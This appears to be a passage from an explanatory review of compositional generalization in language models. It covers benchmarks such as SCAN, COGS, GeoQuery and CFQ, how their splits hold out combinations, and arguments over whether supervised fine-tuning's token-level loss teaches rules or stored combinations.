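# Supervised Fine-Tuning and Compositional Generalization: Why Imitating Target Outputs Can Fall Short, and Training That Aims at Rules

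## Recombining known parts, and how fine-tuning works

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of parts and rules that each occurred in training. For example, a person who has just learned the made-up verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice" (Lake and Baroni, 2018, *Generalization without Systematicity*). Researchers disagree about how far language models have this ability and what kind of training gives it to them. Much of the disagreement concerns supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the common method of adapting a language model to a task by training it to reproduce given outputs. Many researchers argue that SFT teaches a model to copy familiar combinations and leaves it unable to make new ones.

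### A worked example and a definition

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, illustrate the idea with a model that turns short English commands into sequences of actions. Its training examples include these two:

- "jump twice after run" → RUN JUMP JUMP
- "run and turn left" → RUN LTURN

The test is a command that the training examples do not contain:

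- "jump twice and turn left" → JUMP JUMP LTURN

The commands come from SCAN, an artificial language that Lake and Baroni built for such tests. In SCAN, "twice" repeats the actions of whatever it modifies, "and" puts the actions on its left first, and "after" puts the actions on its right first. "Jump twice" gives JUMP JUMP and "turn left" gives LTURN, so "jump twice and turn left" gives JUMP JUMP LTURN. A model that relied on stored outputs might write RUN JUMP JUMP instead, because that was the output for a training command containing "jump twice".

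(Two commands would not be enough to pin these rules down. They stand here for a training set of thousands.)

A primitive is a smallest reusable part of a task, such as a word, an action or a function. Here "jump", "run" and "turn left" are primitives. A composition rule says how primitives combine into a larger meaning or output, as when "x and y" becomes the actions of x followed by the actions of y. Fu and Liu write P for the set of primitives, R for the set of rules, and C for the set of combinations, each of which pairs a rule with the primitives it joins. A test of compositional generalization then has to meet three conditions:

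$$C_{train} \cap C_{test} = \emptyset, \qquad P_{test} \subseteq P_{train}, \qquad R_{test} \subseteq R_{train}$$

In words, no combination appears in both training and test, but every primitive and rule in the test also appears in training. The last two conditions keep the test fair, because if "turn left" had never appeared in training, a wrong answer might mean only that the model had not learned the phrase.

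Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, define the test in much the same way, calling the parts "atoms" and the combinations "compounds". In their example, a model trains on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and is then tested on "Who produced Inception?" They say each atom should also be about as frequent in the test as in training, so that a low score reflects the new compounds and not a shift towards rarer words.

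The definition doesn't specify how much of a test item must be new. In the SCAN example, the model has already seen "jump twice" with its correct output, and only the combination with "turn left" is new. A harder test would also keep "jump twice" out of training and show "twice" only with other verbs. Both tests satisfy the definition, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing exactly what the test designers held out.

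*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans that shows why new combinations matter. A language has ten names and ten predicates, and therefore a hundred possible sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and how a predicate attaches to a name, while another has memorized the hundred sentences separately. Nobody could tell the two speakers apart on those hundred sentences. But if both are taught one sentence with a new name, only the speaker who knows the parts will understand that name with the other nine predicates.

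### Systematicity, productivity and an argument from 1988

Researchers distinguish two ways in which a combination can be new. Systematicity is the recombining of known parts. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) repeats a stock example, that someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". To test systematicity, the researchers look for two words that make sense together but appeared only separately in the model's training data. Productivity is the building of longer or deeper combinations than those in training. To test it, they train a model on short sequences and evaluate it on long ones.

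"Jump twice and turn left" tests systematicity, since it requires three actions, no more than "jump twice after run" already required. "Jump twice and turn left twice" requires four, so it would also test productivity for a model trained on sequences of at most three actions. Other tasks measure size by composition depth, the number of primitives or functions applied in succession, each to the result of the one before. For example, reversing a string and then doubling the result has depth two.

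*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) argues that productivity alone does not entail systematic composition. For example, a system might extend a familiar pattern to any length but still fail when a familiar verb appears in an unfamiliar position.

The question is older than language models. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* argued against the idea that networks of simple connected units, the forerunners of today's neural networks, could explain the mind. They observed that anyone who knows how to say in English that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might know how to say only one of these, because a person can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that thoughts,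 like sentences, have reusable parts, and that the networks of the day were the wrong model of the mind because their architecture did not provide for such parts.

Russin and colleagues present Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument as a dilemma. Either networks fail to behave systematically, or they succeed by implementing an ordinary symbol system, in which case they explain nothing new. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that this proves too much. All sides agreed that a network can implement a symbol system, but the argument relies on features that all networks share, so it implies that even a network implementing a symbol system would lack systematicity. The question still open for machine learning is an empirical one about whether a particular network handles new combinations after a particular course of training. Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed the architecture, while critics of fine-tuning take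 the architecture as given and blame the training.

### From pretraining to rewards

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. During pretraining, it learns from a very large body of text to predict each token from those before it. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave a large base model the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with fragments of typical web-page text.

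Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token prediction, but on chosen pairs of an input and a target output, which is the reference answer for that input. For the pair "run and turn left" → RUN LTURN, assuming for simplicity that each action is one token, training raises the probability of RUN directly after the command, then of LTURN after the command and RUN, then of stopping. Lambert calls this a per-token update. Each target token supplies its own correction, and the model never has to generate its own answer.

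In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own output for a given input, something scores that output, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the kind relevant here, a program does the scoring. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, lists a unit test and an exact-match check as examples. An outcome reward scores the finished output, not each token. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) treats it as 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, and describes the aim of training as maximizing the average reward over the model's own responses.

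Both methods can use the same pairs. SFT shows the model the reference answer token by token, whereas reinforcement learning uses that answer only to check the model's output. The check gives much less information per attempt. If the model responds to "run and turn left" with LTURN RUN, it scores 0, as it would for gibberish, and the score does not indicate which token was wrong. Also, when a model almost never produces a correct output, nearly every reward is 0, and common algorithms such as GRPO, which compares several sampled outputs for the same input, have almost no differences in reward to learn from. Fu and Liu therefore begin with a round of SFT and apply rewards afterwards.

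### Two ways of scoring

Exact match counts an output as correct only if all of it matches the reference. For "jump twice and turn left", both JUMP LTURN and JUMP LTURN JUMP score 0, although the second contains all the right actions. Exact match suits compositional tests because a rule misapplied in one place yields a wrong result. It is also harder on long outputs. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it will get a three-token output entirely right about 86% of the time and a 24-token output about 29% of the time. Some of the drop on long commands can therefore come from accumulated small errors, even in a model that usually applies each rule correctly.

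Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. Suppose that a model answers four commands three times each:

| Command | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right |
| B | wrong | right | wrong |
| C | wrong | wrong | right |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Only command A has a correct first sample, so pass@1 is 1/4, or 25%. The model solves A and B within two samples, so pass@2 is 50%, and A, B and C within three, so pass@3 is 75%.

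The gap between pass@1 and pass@3 comes from B and C, where the model can produce the correct output but does not do so reliably. On D it has not produced the correct output at all. Training that turned B and C into rows like A would triple pass@1 and leave pass@3 unchanged, but the model may not have learned anything new about combining. Results at large values of k are harder to interpret because lucky guesses can count as successes. SCAN has six actions, which gives 216 possible three-action sequences, and a program that picked among them at random would have about an even chance of producing JUMP JUMP LTURN within 150 tries.

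### Three versions of the claim

The general claim about SFT is that training a model to reproduce target outputs teaches it familiar combinations and not the rules behind them. Researchers who agree that this happens can still disagree about why it happens.

Fu and Liu blame the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In SFT, the loss is low when the model gives each target token a high probability. They argue that correctness depends on the whole output, and that an output can look plausible at every step while breaking the rule. For example, JUMP LTURN is an ordinary SCAN sequence, but it is the wrong output for "jump twice and turn left" because it has only one JUMP. On this view, the same training pairs would be good enough if the model were scored on complete outputs. However, a model that gave every target token a probability of 1 would also get every complete training output right,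 so the two aims have the same ideal solution on the training examples. The loss is at fault only if the two methods lead to different behaviour on new inputs, which experiments would have to test.

In another version, the fault lies in the examples. If a model can do well on the training set by storing combinations, as Evans's second speaker does with a hundred sentences, then no loss will push it to do anything else. Lake and Baroni point out that their training data contained enough evidence to learn the rules. That may well be so, but a model might still be able to fit the data without learning them. On this view, the remedy is to keep SFT and change the tasks so that storing combinations is no longer enough.

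The problem may also lie in what the target contains. JUMP JUMP LTURN is the result of applying rules, but it does not include the rules themselves. Lake and Baroni write the missing knowledge as equations, in which the translation of "x and y" is the translation of x followed by that of y, and the translation of "x twice" is the translation of x repeated twice. A training target could include such a rule, or a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning before the answer) that applies the rule step by step. SFT on these targets would still train the model to imitate them token by token, but the model would be imitating a rule or its application.

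More than one of these explanations may be true, and experiments do not always distinguish between them. Reinforcement learning changes both the loss and the training text, since the model learns from its own outputs. If the model is allowed to reason before it answers, those outputs can include steps that the reference answers lack. A gain from reinforcement learning is therefore weak evidence that the SFT loss in particular was the problem. Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) is a useful control because it keeps the SFT loss and changes only the text. It samples outputs from the model, discards the wrong ones and fine-tunes the model on the rest.

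## How the benchmarks hold out combinations, and what their scores show

To separate these explanations, researchers need to control which combinations a model sees in training. SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ have become the standard benchmarks for this purpose. Each pairs English inputs with formal outputs and comes with one or more splits, or divisions of the pairs into a training set and a test set. A random split assigns pairs at random, while a compositional split reserves certain combinations for the test set.

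### SCAN, COGS and GeoQuery

SCAN is small enough to list completely. Its grammar has no recursion, meaning that phrases cannot nest inside one another without limit, so it generates exactly 20,910 commands. They use only 13 words. Besides "twice", "and" and "after", the words include modifiers such as "opposite", which makes the agent turn to face backward before it acts:

- "jump opposite left and walk thrice" → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

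Lake and Baroni made a length split that trains on all 16,990 commands needing at most 22 actions and tests on the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. Their "jump" split trains on "jump" by itself and on every command made from the other verbs, such as "run twice", then tests on all the longer commands with "jump". Their "turn left" split does the same with "turn left".

SCAN covers very little of English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, wrote a broader grammar, whose sentence types make up 70–80% of the sentences people actually use, by one count over five collections of English text. The model has to translate each sentence into a logical form, a formal statement of who did what. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the logical form has four parts:

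- `*cake(x_4)`: word 4 is "cake", and the asterisk marks a noun with "the"
- `hedgehog(x_1)`: word 1 is "hedgehog"
- `eat.agent(x_2, x_1)`: the agent of the eating is the hedgehog
- `eat.theme(x_2, x_4)`: the theme (the thing affected) is the cake

Each number is the position of a word in the sentence, counting from zero, so x_2 stands for the eating event that "ate" describes.

COGS has 24,155 training examples and tests 21 kinds of new combination, with 1,000 examples of each. In 18 of them, a familiar word appears in a familiar structure where it did not occur in training. For example, "hedgehog" is only a subject in training, and the test makes it an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Kim and Linzen call this lexical generalization. The other three kinds require structural generalization, because the sentence structure itself is new. In one, phrases like "the cake on the plate"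 are only objects in training, and the test makes them subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". The other two nest phrases or clauses more deeply. Training stops at depth 2, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and the test covers depths 3 to 12.

GeoQuery differs from both because people wrote its 880 questions, which are about US geography. Each question comes with a database query. *Learning to Generalize Compositionally by Transferring Across Semantic Parsing Tasks* (2021) gives this pair, in which m0 replaces the name of a place:

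- "what states border m0" → `answer(intersection(state, next_to_2(m0)))`

A random split of such data is easier than it looks, because people can word a request for the same query in many ways. If every query in the test set also appears in training, the model only has to pick the right stored query for each question, which *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018) calls classification. That paper proposed keeping each query in only one set. In *Span-based Semantic Parsing for Compositional Generalization*, Herzig and Berant (2020) followed this procedure for GeoQuery. They replaced each place name with its type, so that otherwise identical queries about New York and Utah share a template, and then kept all examples of a template in the same set. Their template split has 544 training examples, 276 test examples and 60 for tuning. Their length split uses the 280 longest queries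 as the test set.

### CFQ and compound divergence

In all of these splits, a person decided which property to hold out. For CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), Keysers and colleagues had an algorithm choose. The dataset contains 239,357 questions, each with a query in the language SPARQL for Freebase, a public database of facts. A short pair looks like this:

- "Was M0 a screenwriter" → `select count(*) where {M0 a ns:film.writer}`

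A program generated every question by applying rules from a set of 443, and it recorded which rules it applied and how it connected them. The atoms in CFQ are these rules, and the compounds are groups of rules applied together. With that record, the researchers could measure how far a training set and a test set differ in their atoms and in their compounds. They use one formula for both:

$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

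Here p_k is the share of item k in the training set and q_k its share in the test set. The items are atoms for the atom divergence, where α is 0.5, and compounds for the compound divergence, where α is 0.1. Keysers and colleagues weight the compound counts to avoid counting a group of rules twice when it nearly always occurs inside a larger one. If every item has the same share in both sets, the sum is 1 and the divergence is 0. If the sets have no items in common, the divergence is 1.

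The exponent of 0.1 matters. Suppose that there are only two compounds, X and Y, and that X makes up 10% of the training set and 90% of the test set. The sum is then

$$0.1^{0.1} \times 0.9^{0.9} + 0.9^{0.1} \times 0.1^{0.9} \approx 0.85$$

and the compound divergence is only 0.15, although the proportions are very different. If the designers now remove X from training altogether, the first term becomes zero and the divergence jumps to 0.87. With an exponent of 0.5, the same change would move it only from 0.40 to 0.68. Compound divergence therefore depends mostly on whether the training set contains a compound at all. For atoms, the researchers want the proportions themselves to match, and 0.5 is better for that.

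To build a split, the algorithm starts with two empty sets and adds questions one at a time, choosing each to keep the two divergences close to their targets. It can also remove questions if it gets stuck. The three maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits of CFQ have an atom divergence of 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7. Each has about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions. The test questions use the same rules about as often as the training questions do, but combine them in ways that rarely or never appear in training.

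A divergence of 0.7 still leaves some compounds in both the training and test sets, so these splits don't strictly meet the condition that the two sets share no combinations. Kim and Linzen also object that the sets may not differ in any principled linguistic way. In COGS, by contrast, researchers can say exactly which combination is new, and it never occurs in training. CFQ's advantages are its breadth and a difficulty that researchers can adjust. Keysers and colleagues made splits with a range of compound divergences and found that accuracy fell as divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in length for only 11–22%.

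The method needs a record of the rules behind each question, which human-written data lacks. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) instead defines atoms and compounds on the queries alone. In GeoQuery, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. The paper's version of the MCD split divides GeoQuery into two halves of 440 examples.

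### The first scores

The table gives the first published results, which date from 2018 to 2020. The networks were tiny by today's standards, and those for SCAN, COGS and CFQ had no pretraining.

| Split | Best score, random split | Best score, this split |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer action sequences | 99.8% | 20.8% |
| SCAN, "jump" | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| COGS, 21 kinds of new combination | 99% | 35% |
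| CFQ, MCD splits | 98.5% | 18.9% |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 87.1% | 67.0% |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 87.1% | 26.1% |

The SCAN, COGS and CFQ figures come from the papers that introduced those benchmarks. The GeoQuery figures come from Herzig and Berant's tests of general-purpose networks, in which a query was correct if running it returned the right answer, a more lenient standard than exact match. Herzig and Berant also built a specialized parser that assigns a piece of the query to each stretch of the question and then joins the pieces. It scored 82.2% on new templates and 63.6% on longer queries, so at least part of the general-purpose networks' failure came from their design, not the data.

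The drops are large everywhere except on "turn left", and the contrast with "jump" shows how much a small detail of the split can matter. Both splits train on a command only on its own and then test it in combination. But SCAN translates "walk left" as LTURN WALK, so the action LTURN occurs in thousands of training outputs whose commands don't contain "turn left", while JUMP occurs only in the output of "jump" itself. When Lake and Baroni added eight longer "jump" commands to the training set, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The network could learn to combine "jump", but it needed dozens of examples where a person would presumably need one. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a reply to Lake and Baroni intended to help later work towards better tests, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization.

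Models fail on some longer outputs because they stop too soon. When Lake and Baroni forced the network to continue until its output had the correct number of actions on the SCAN length split, the best model's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. In COGS, 90.3% of the errors on deeply nested sentences were outputs that ended too early. A model that stops too early has still failed the task, but it may have stopped because it learned how long outputs usually are, not because it failed to learn what "and" means.

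The average COGS score also obscures a difference between lexical and structural generalization. The 2020 models scored at or near zero on all three structural kinds. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical kinds as learning to fill fixed templates. These make up 18 of the 21 kinds, so a model that got every lexical example right and every structural example wrong would score 85.7%. Scores in the low eighties, such as those Fu and Liu report for fine-tuned models, are therefore possible without any structural generalization.

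GeoQuery is very small, with only 276 test questions. If a model gets about half of them right, its score has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points either way. A difference of two or three points between training methods on GeoQuery therefore needs support from the other benchmarks.

### Artificial tasks and the models that researchers test

Many later studies use artificial functions, short programs or operations on data structures instead of English, partly because these let researchers control depth separately from output length. In SCAN, the four-word command "jump around left thrice" needs 24 actions, and in COGS a deeper sentence always has a longer logical form. If a model fails on these items, it's hard to tell whether depth or length caused the failure. With functions on strings, a researcher can apply two functions or six and keep the output the same length, for example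 by using only functions that reorder the letters.

The other reason is that answers are easy to check. A program can run the functions and compute the correct result for any combination, so researchers can generate as many test items as they like without anyone labelling them. They can also judge the result regardless of how the model wrote it. COGS, by contrast, scores whether a model reproduces one particular notation, although it is supposed to test whether the model works out meanings. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of that notation that strongly affect scores, and concludes that they call the benchmark's validity into question.

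Artificial tasks do not closely resemble ordinary use. Shaw and colleagues compared several methods and found that success on SCAN did not correlate with success on human-written questions. By then, several specialized designs had reached 100% on SCAN, but most had been tested only on synthetic data. Gains on invented functions could also fail to carry over to ordinary use.

Researchers still used the older benchmarks in 2026, mostly with small models. Fu and Liu fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two 2024 models with seven and eight billion parameters. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) trains Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on SCAN and COGS. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) varies the share of SCAN commands in training from 4% to 80% and finds that models trained on smaller shares do worse on new combinations.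 *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) uses a SCAN split with a new primitive only to check its copy of an older recurrent network. The strongest current models seem to have no published 2026 scores on any of the four benchmarks. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues tested models of up to 540 billion parameters in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2022) and found that fine-tuning a larger model generally helped little. But that was four years ago, and the table of first scores is not a reliable guide to what AI can do now.

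### Combination leakage

The first networks were trained only on the benchmark's training set, so their designers knew which combinations were new to them. Nobody knows this about a pretrained model, because its pretraining data may include the held-out combinations. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this problem combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*. For example, a language model's pretraining text certainly contains "jump twice" somewhere, even if a SCAN split holds it out. All four datasets have also been public for years, so the pretraining text may include the test items with their answers.

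Leakage should mostly push scores up, so it can't easily explain a failure. It also matters less when researchers compare two ways of training the same pretrained model, as in the dispute over SFT, because both versions start with the same exposure. Leakage could still distort the comparison if one method is better at drawing out combinations the model already knew, because on the benchmark this would look just like learning to combine.

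### Right answers from the wrong rule

Even when a test uses a truly new combination, it shows only the model's output. Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, points out that a test result can't distinguish a model that learned the rule from one that learned a substitute that gives the same answers on the test set. A program with the COGS grammar written in by hand would get every answer right without having learned anything.

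In the run that Lake and Baroni examined, the network made only 45 errors on SCAN's "turn left" split, all on commands that joined something to plain "turn left" or to "turn left thrice". For example, it correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. Someone who knew what "turn left" and "and" mean would be unlikely to make that pattern of mistakes, so the network had not learned the rule, despite its high score.

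Harder tests reduce the problem but don't remove it, because any test is finite and a rule such as "x and y" covers commands of every length. Wei's definition of structural generalization therefore requires correct answers at every depth. From this definition, Wei argues that, given a standard assumption in complexity theory, a pure Transformer cannot learn structural generalization from examples, even if it writes out intermediate steps. Because the argument depends on unlimited depth, it does not imply that a Transformer will fail COGS, where the deepest sentences have depth 12.

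### Whether language follows rules

A different objection is that the benchmarks test for the wrong thing. In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025), Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg argue that people produce and understand language using a huge network of learned patterns, many tied to particular words and contexts, rather than by applying general rules to words. For example, green tea is more yellow than green, and a green card is a permit. "Twice" is one of the words that SCAN tests, but "think twice" means to hesitate, not to think two times. If human language works like this, a language model that departs from strict rules may be behaving as people do. This is a minority view among researchers, or was recently. Weissweiler and colleagues cite a survey of 79 language researchers in which 87% considered language models insufficiently compositional.

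The objection is partly valid for COGS. One of its 21 tests requires a model that has seen "Jane shipped the cake to John" to interpret "Jane shipped John the cake". English speakers don't extend this pattern to every verb, and would reject "Emma donated the museum the book". Kim and Linzen acknowledge this and included only verbs that allow the change. They say COGS measures whether a model generalizes, not whether it generalizes too far.

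However, the objection doesn't explain the early failures. The first COGS models were trained only on sentences generated by strict rules, and they failed on "The cake on the table burned", which is neither an idiom nor an exception. Pretrained models have learned many exceptions, so it is more plausible that some of their failures reflect ordinary usage. The objection doesn't apply to artificial functions or programs, because their designers set the rules. Weissweiler and colleagues themselves say that rules are crucial for generalization in mathematics, logic and programming languages.

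### Asking for the rule

Xu and colleagues try to avoid both leakage and the reliance on outputs by holding out no examples. The model sees all of them and has to write a program that reproduces them, and they score how compactly the program does so.

The input in their task is a string of four letters, and the output is a four-by-four grid of cells, each filled or empty. The first letter is A or B, the second C or D, the third E or F, and the fourth G or H, which makes 16 possible inputs. Each letter controls four cells of its own, and swapping the letter for its alternative flips all four. In the simplest setting, the first letter controls the first row, the second letter the second row, and so on. If A fills the first and third cells of the top row, B fills the second and fourth, whatever the other letters are.

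Xu and colleagues convert the model's program into a table of mappings and count the letters and cells in it. A program that has found the structure needs eight entries, one for each letter, and each entry links one letter to four cells. The size of that table is 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that simply stores the examples needs 16 entries, each linking four letters to sixteen cells, which gives 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Every grid that the program gets wrong adds 20, the cost of storing that example separately. With L for the total, kept between 40 and 320, the score is

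$$\mathcal{C} = 100 \times \frac{320 - L}{320 - 40}$$

In the simplest setting, the programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote had an average table size of 45.83 and got 0.70 of the 16 grids wrong. L is therefore 45.83 + 20 × 0.70 = 59.83, and the score is 100 × (320 − 59.83) / 280 = 92.9. (For some other models the same sum comes out slightly off, because Xu and colleagues limit L separately for each of 30 versions of the task before they average.)

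The other settings change only which cells a letter controls. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in all four:

| Cells that each letter controls | Table size | Wrong grids out of 16 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row | 45.83 | 0.70 | 92.92 |
| One block of two by two | 197.03 | 0.13 | 42.96 |
| One column | 234.90 | 0.00 | 30.39 |
| Four random cells | 292.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |

These programs produce almost perfect outputs in every setting, but their sizes show that they move from a rule towards a list of stored examples. GPT-4o failed in the opposite way. In the row setting it wrote short programs, with an average size of 46.67, but they got an average of 15.70 of the 16 grids wrong, and it scored 0. Xu and colleagues suggest that models do best on rows because they read the grid as text, which puts the cells of a row next to each other but separates the cells of a column. The examples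 contain enough information to find the structure in every setting, since there are always two inputs to compare that differ in a single letter.

The models in these main experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date. The method also has weaknesses that newer models wouldn't remove. A list of 16 stored examples is a correct program, so a model that writes one hasn't made a mistake and might have been able to write a shorter program. Xu and colleagues also rely on hand-made procedures to turn programs into tables, which limits them to simple tasks. To check whether poor programming skill was to blame for the failures, they described the rules of the random-cell setting in plain English. The four models they tried then wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time, which suggests they had failed earlier because they lacked the rule.

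It is less clear what a model's programs show about how it answers ordinary questions. Xu and colleagues also ran a conventional test, showing each model eight of the examples and asking for the outputs of unseen inputs. In the row setting, Qwen-Max got all the outputs right but scored only 46.67 for its programs. In the column setting, the newer DeepSeek-V3.2, in its reasoning mode, got 53% right and scored 0 for its programs, while QwQ-Plus got 10% right and scored 23.31. The two measures did not correlate significantly. A model can apparently combine parts correctly without being able to state the rule, so a low program score is not good evidence that it can't generalize.

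## Why fitting target outputs can reward imitation

The argument against SFT starts from its loss. For an input x and a target output of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Each term in the cross-entropy loss, also known as negative log-likelihood or log loss, depends on the probability the model gives to one target token. The term is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01.

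The symbols after the bar are the model's input at that step. They include the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the model later answers a command by itself, its input contains its own earlier tokens instead. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that debates about next-token prediction often confuse these two situations, and much of the argument depends on distinguishing them.

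### A low average loss with a wrong output

Take the SCAN command "jump around left thrice after run opposite right twice". "Around left" means turning left and jumping four times over, so the correct output has 30 actions:

- RTURN RTURN RUN, two times (6 actions)
- LTURN JUMP, twelve times (24 actions)

Suppose a model treats "after" as if it were "and". It predicts that the jumping part comes first, so it gives the correct first token, RTURN, a probability of only 0.05 and LTURN nearly all the rest. Under teacher forcing, it still receives RTURN as the next input. Which part comes first can be determined from that token, and the model gives each of the other 29 tokens a probability of 0.99.

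The loss is 3.00 for the first token and 0.29 for the other 29 together, for a total of 3.29, or 0.11 per token. Guessing evenly among SCAN's six actions would average 1.79 per token. But when the model generates the answer itself, always picking the most probable token, it starts with LTURN, which is wrong, so its exact match is 0.

A second model might give all 30 tokens a probability of 0.9. Its average loss would also be 0.11, but picking the most probable token each time would produce the correct output. The average token loss is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has the structure right.

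Real outputs can be nearly right in the same way. Fu and Liu report that one version of Llama-3.1-8B produced 98% of the required kinds of action on SCAN's length split and matched 92% of the pattern position by position, but 23% of its outputs matched the target exactly. They had trained that version with rewards after SFT, so such a gap is not unique to SFT.

### How small errors compound

Small errors accumulate over long outputs. If a model gets each next token wrong with probability ε, an output of T tokens is completely correct with probability (1 − ε)^T. The usual derivation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every position.

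Under exact match, the first mistake makes the score 0, so the score depends only on how often the model errs at each position when everything before it is correct. Whether one error leads to others doesn't affect the score, though it does matter on longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models err more after seeing their own past errors, and that Gemma3 12B did better when it could see only its most recent turns. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that this effect appeared regardless of model size but disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

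The gap between training on correct prefixes and generating from one's own, which researchers call exposure bias, therefore can't explain low exact match on a task like SCAN. By the time the model has a wrong prefix, it has already failed. (A chain of thought is different, because a model can make a mistake there and still recover.)

The assumption of equal error rates is more doubtful. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the tokens into a few key ones, which depend on distant context, and many easy ones. Other researchers' measurements put the key tokens at roughly 5–10% of ordinary text. If an output has n tokens, of which k are key, the formula becomes

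$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{\,n-k}$$

For example, suppose that 3 of 30 tokens are key and have an error rate of 5%, while the others have an error rate of 0.1%. The output is completely correct 83% of the time, about the same as if all 30 tokens shared the average error rate. If the output grows to 200 tokens but still has only three key ones, it is completely correct 70% of the time, compared with 31% if every token had the average error rate from the 30-token case. SCAN is somewhat like this, since changing "twice" to "thrice" can add eight actions without adding a word to the command. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the output length, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured that number and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

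### The whole output is already in the loss

Fu and Liu say that token-level training fails to capture the global structure of an output. There is a good mathematical reply to this. Probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their logarithms add:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}) = \log p(y_1, \ldots, y_T \mid x)$$

The SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the complete target. In the SCAN example, the total loss of 3.29 means that the model would produce the whole output with probability e^(−3.29), or 3.7%, if it sampled its tokens. The loss looked low only because it was divided by 30.

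Theory also supports this reply. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied learners that imitate an expert's sequences of actions, which includes next-token prediction as a special case. They proved that with log loss, the number of examples required doesn't have to grow with sequence length. The main conditions are that some setting of the model can reproduce the expert, that the set of possible models isn't too complex, and that the total reward for a sequence stays within a fixed range. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer sequences did not make the imitator worse. Results for text generation were largely similar, though less clear-cut.

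If no setting of the model can reproduce the target, the guarantee fails. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved that errors can then grow with output length. In the worst case, this happens with any objective that adds up separate losses for each token, so here the form of the loss is at fault. They also showed that another estimator avoids the problem but is computationally impractical. A model with billions of parameters can probably reproduce SCAN's targets, because SCAN's whole grammar is tiny.

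However, these guarantees apply to new examples from the same source as the training data, and a compositional split is designed to break that condition. The reply therefore answers the objection that the loss ignores structure, but it doesn't show that a model with a low training loss will handle new combinations.

### Two solutions with the same loss

Suppose the training set contains only the first five commands in this table. One model applies the rule that "twice" repeats an action. The other has stored five fragments and ignores any word it can't match to one of them.

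| Command | In training? | Output from the rule | Output from stored fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | yes | RUN | RUN |
| walk | yes | WALK | WALK |
| jump | yes | JUMP | JUMP |
| run twice | yes | RUN RUN | RUN RUN |
| walk twice | yes | WALK WALK | WALK WALK |
| jump twice | no | JUMP JUMP | JUMP |

If both models give the target outputs a probability of 1, both have a training loss of 0, and further training will change neither. The data are compatible with the rule but also with other solutions, which is called underdetermination. The loss contains no term for the number of stored fragments, so it does not favour the more compact solution.

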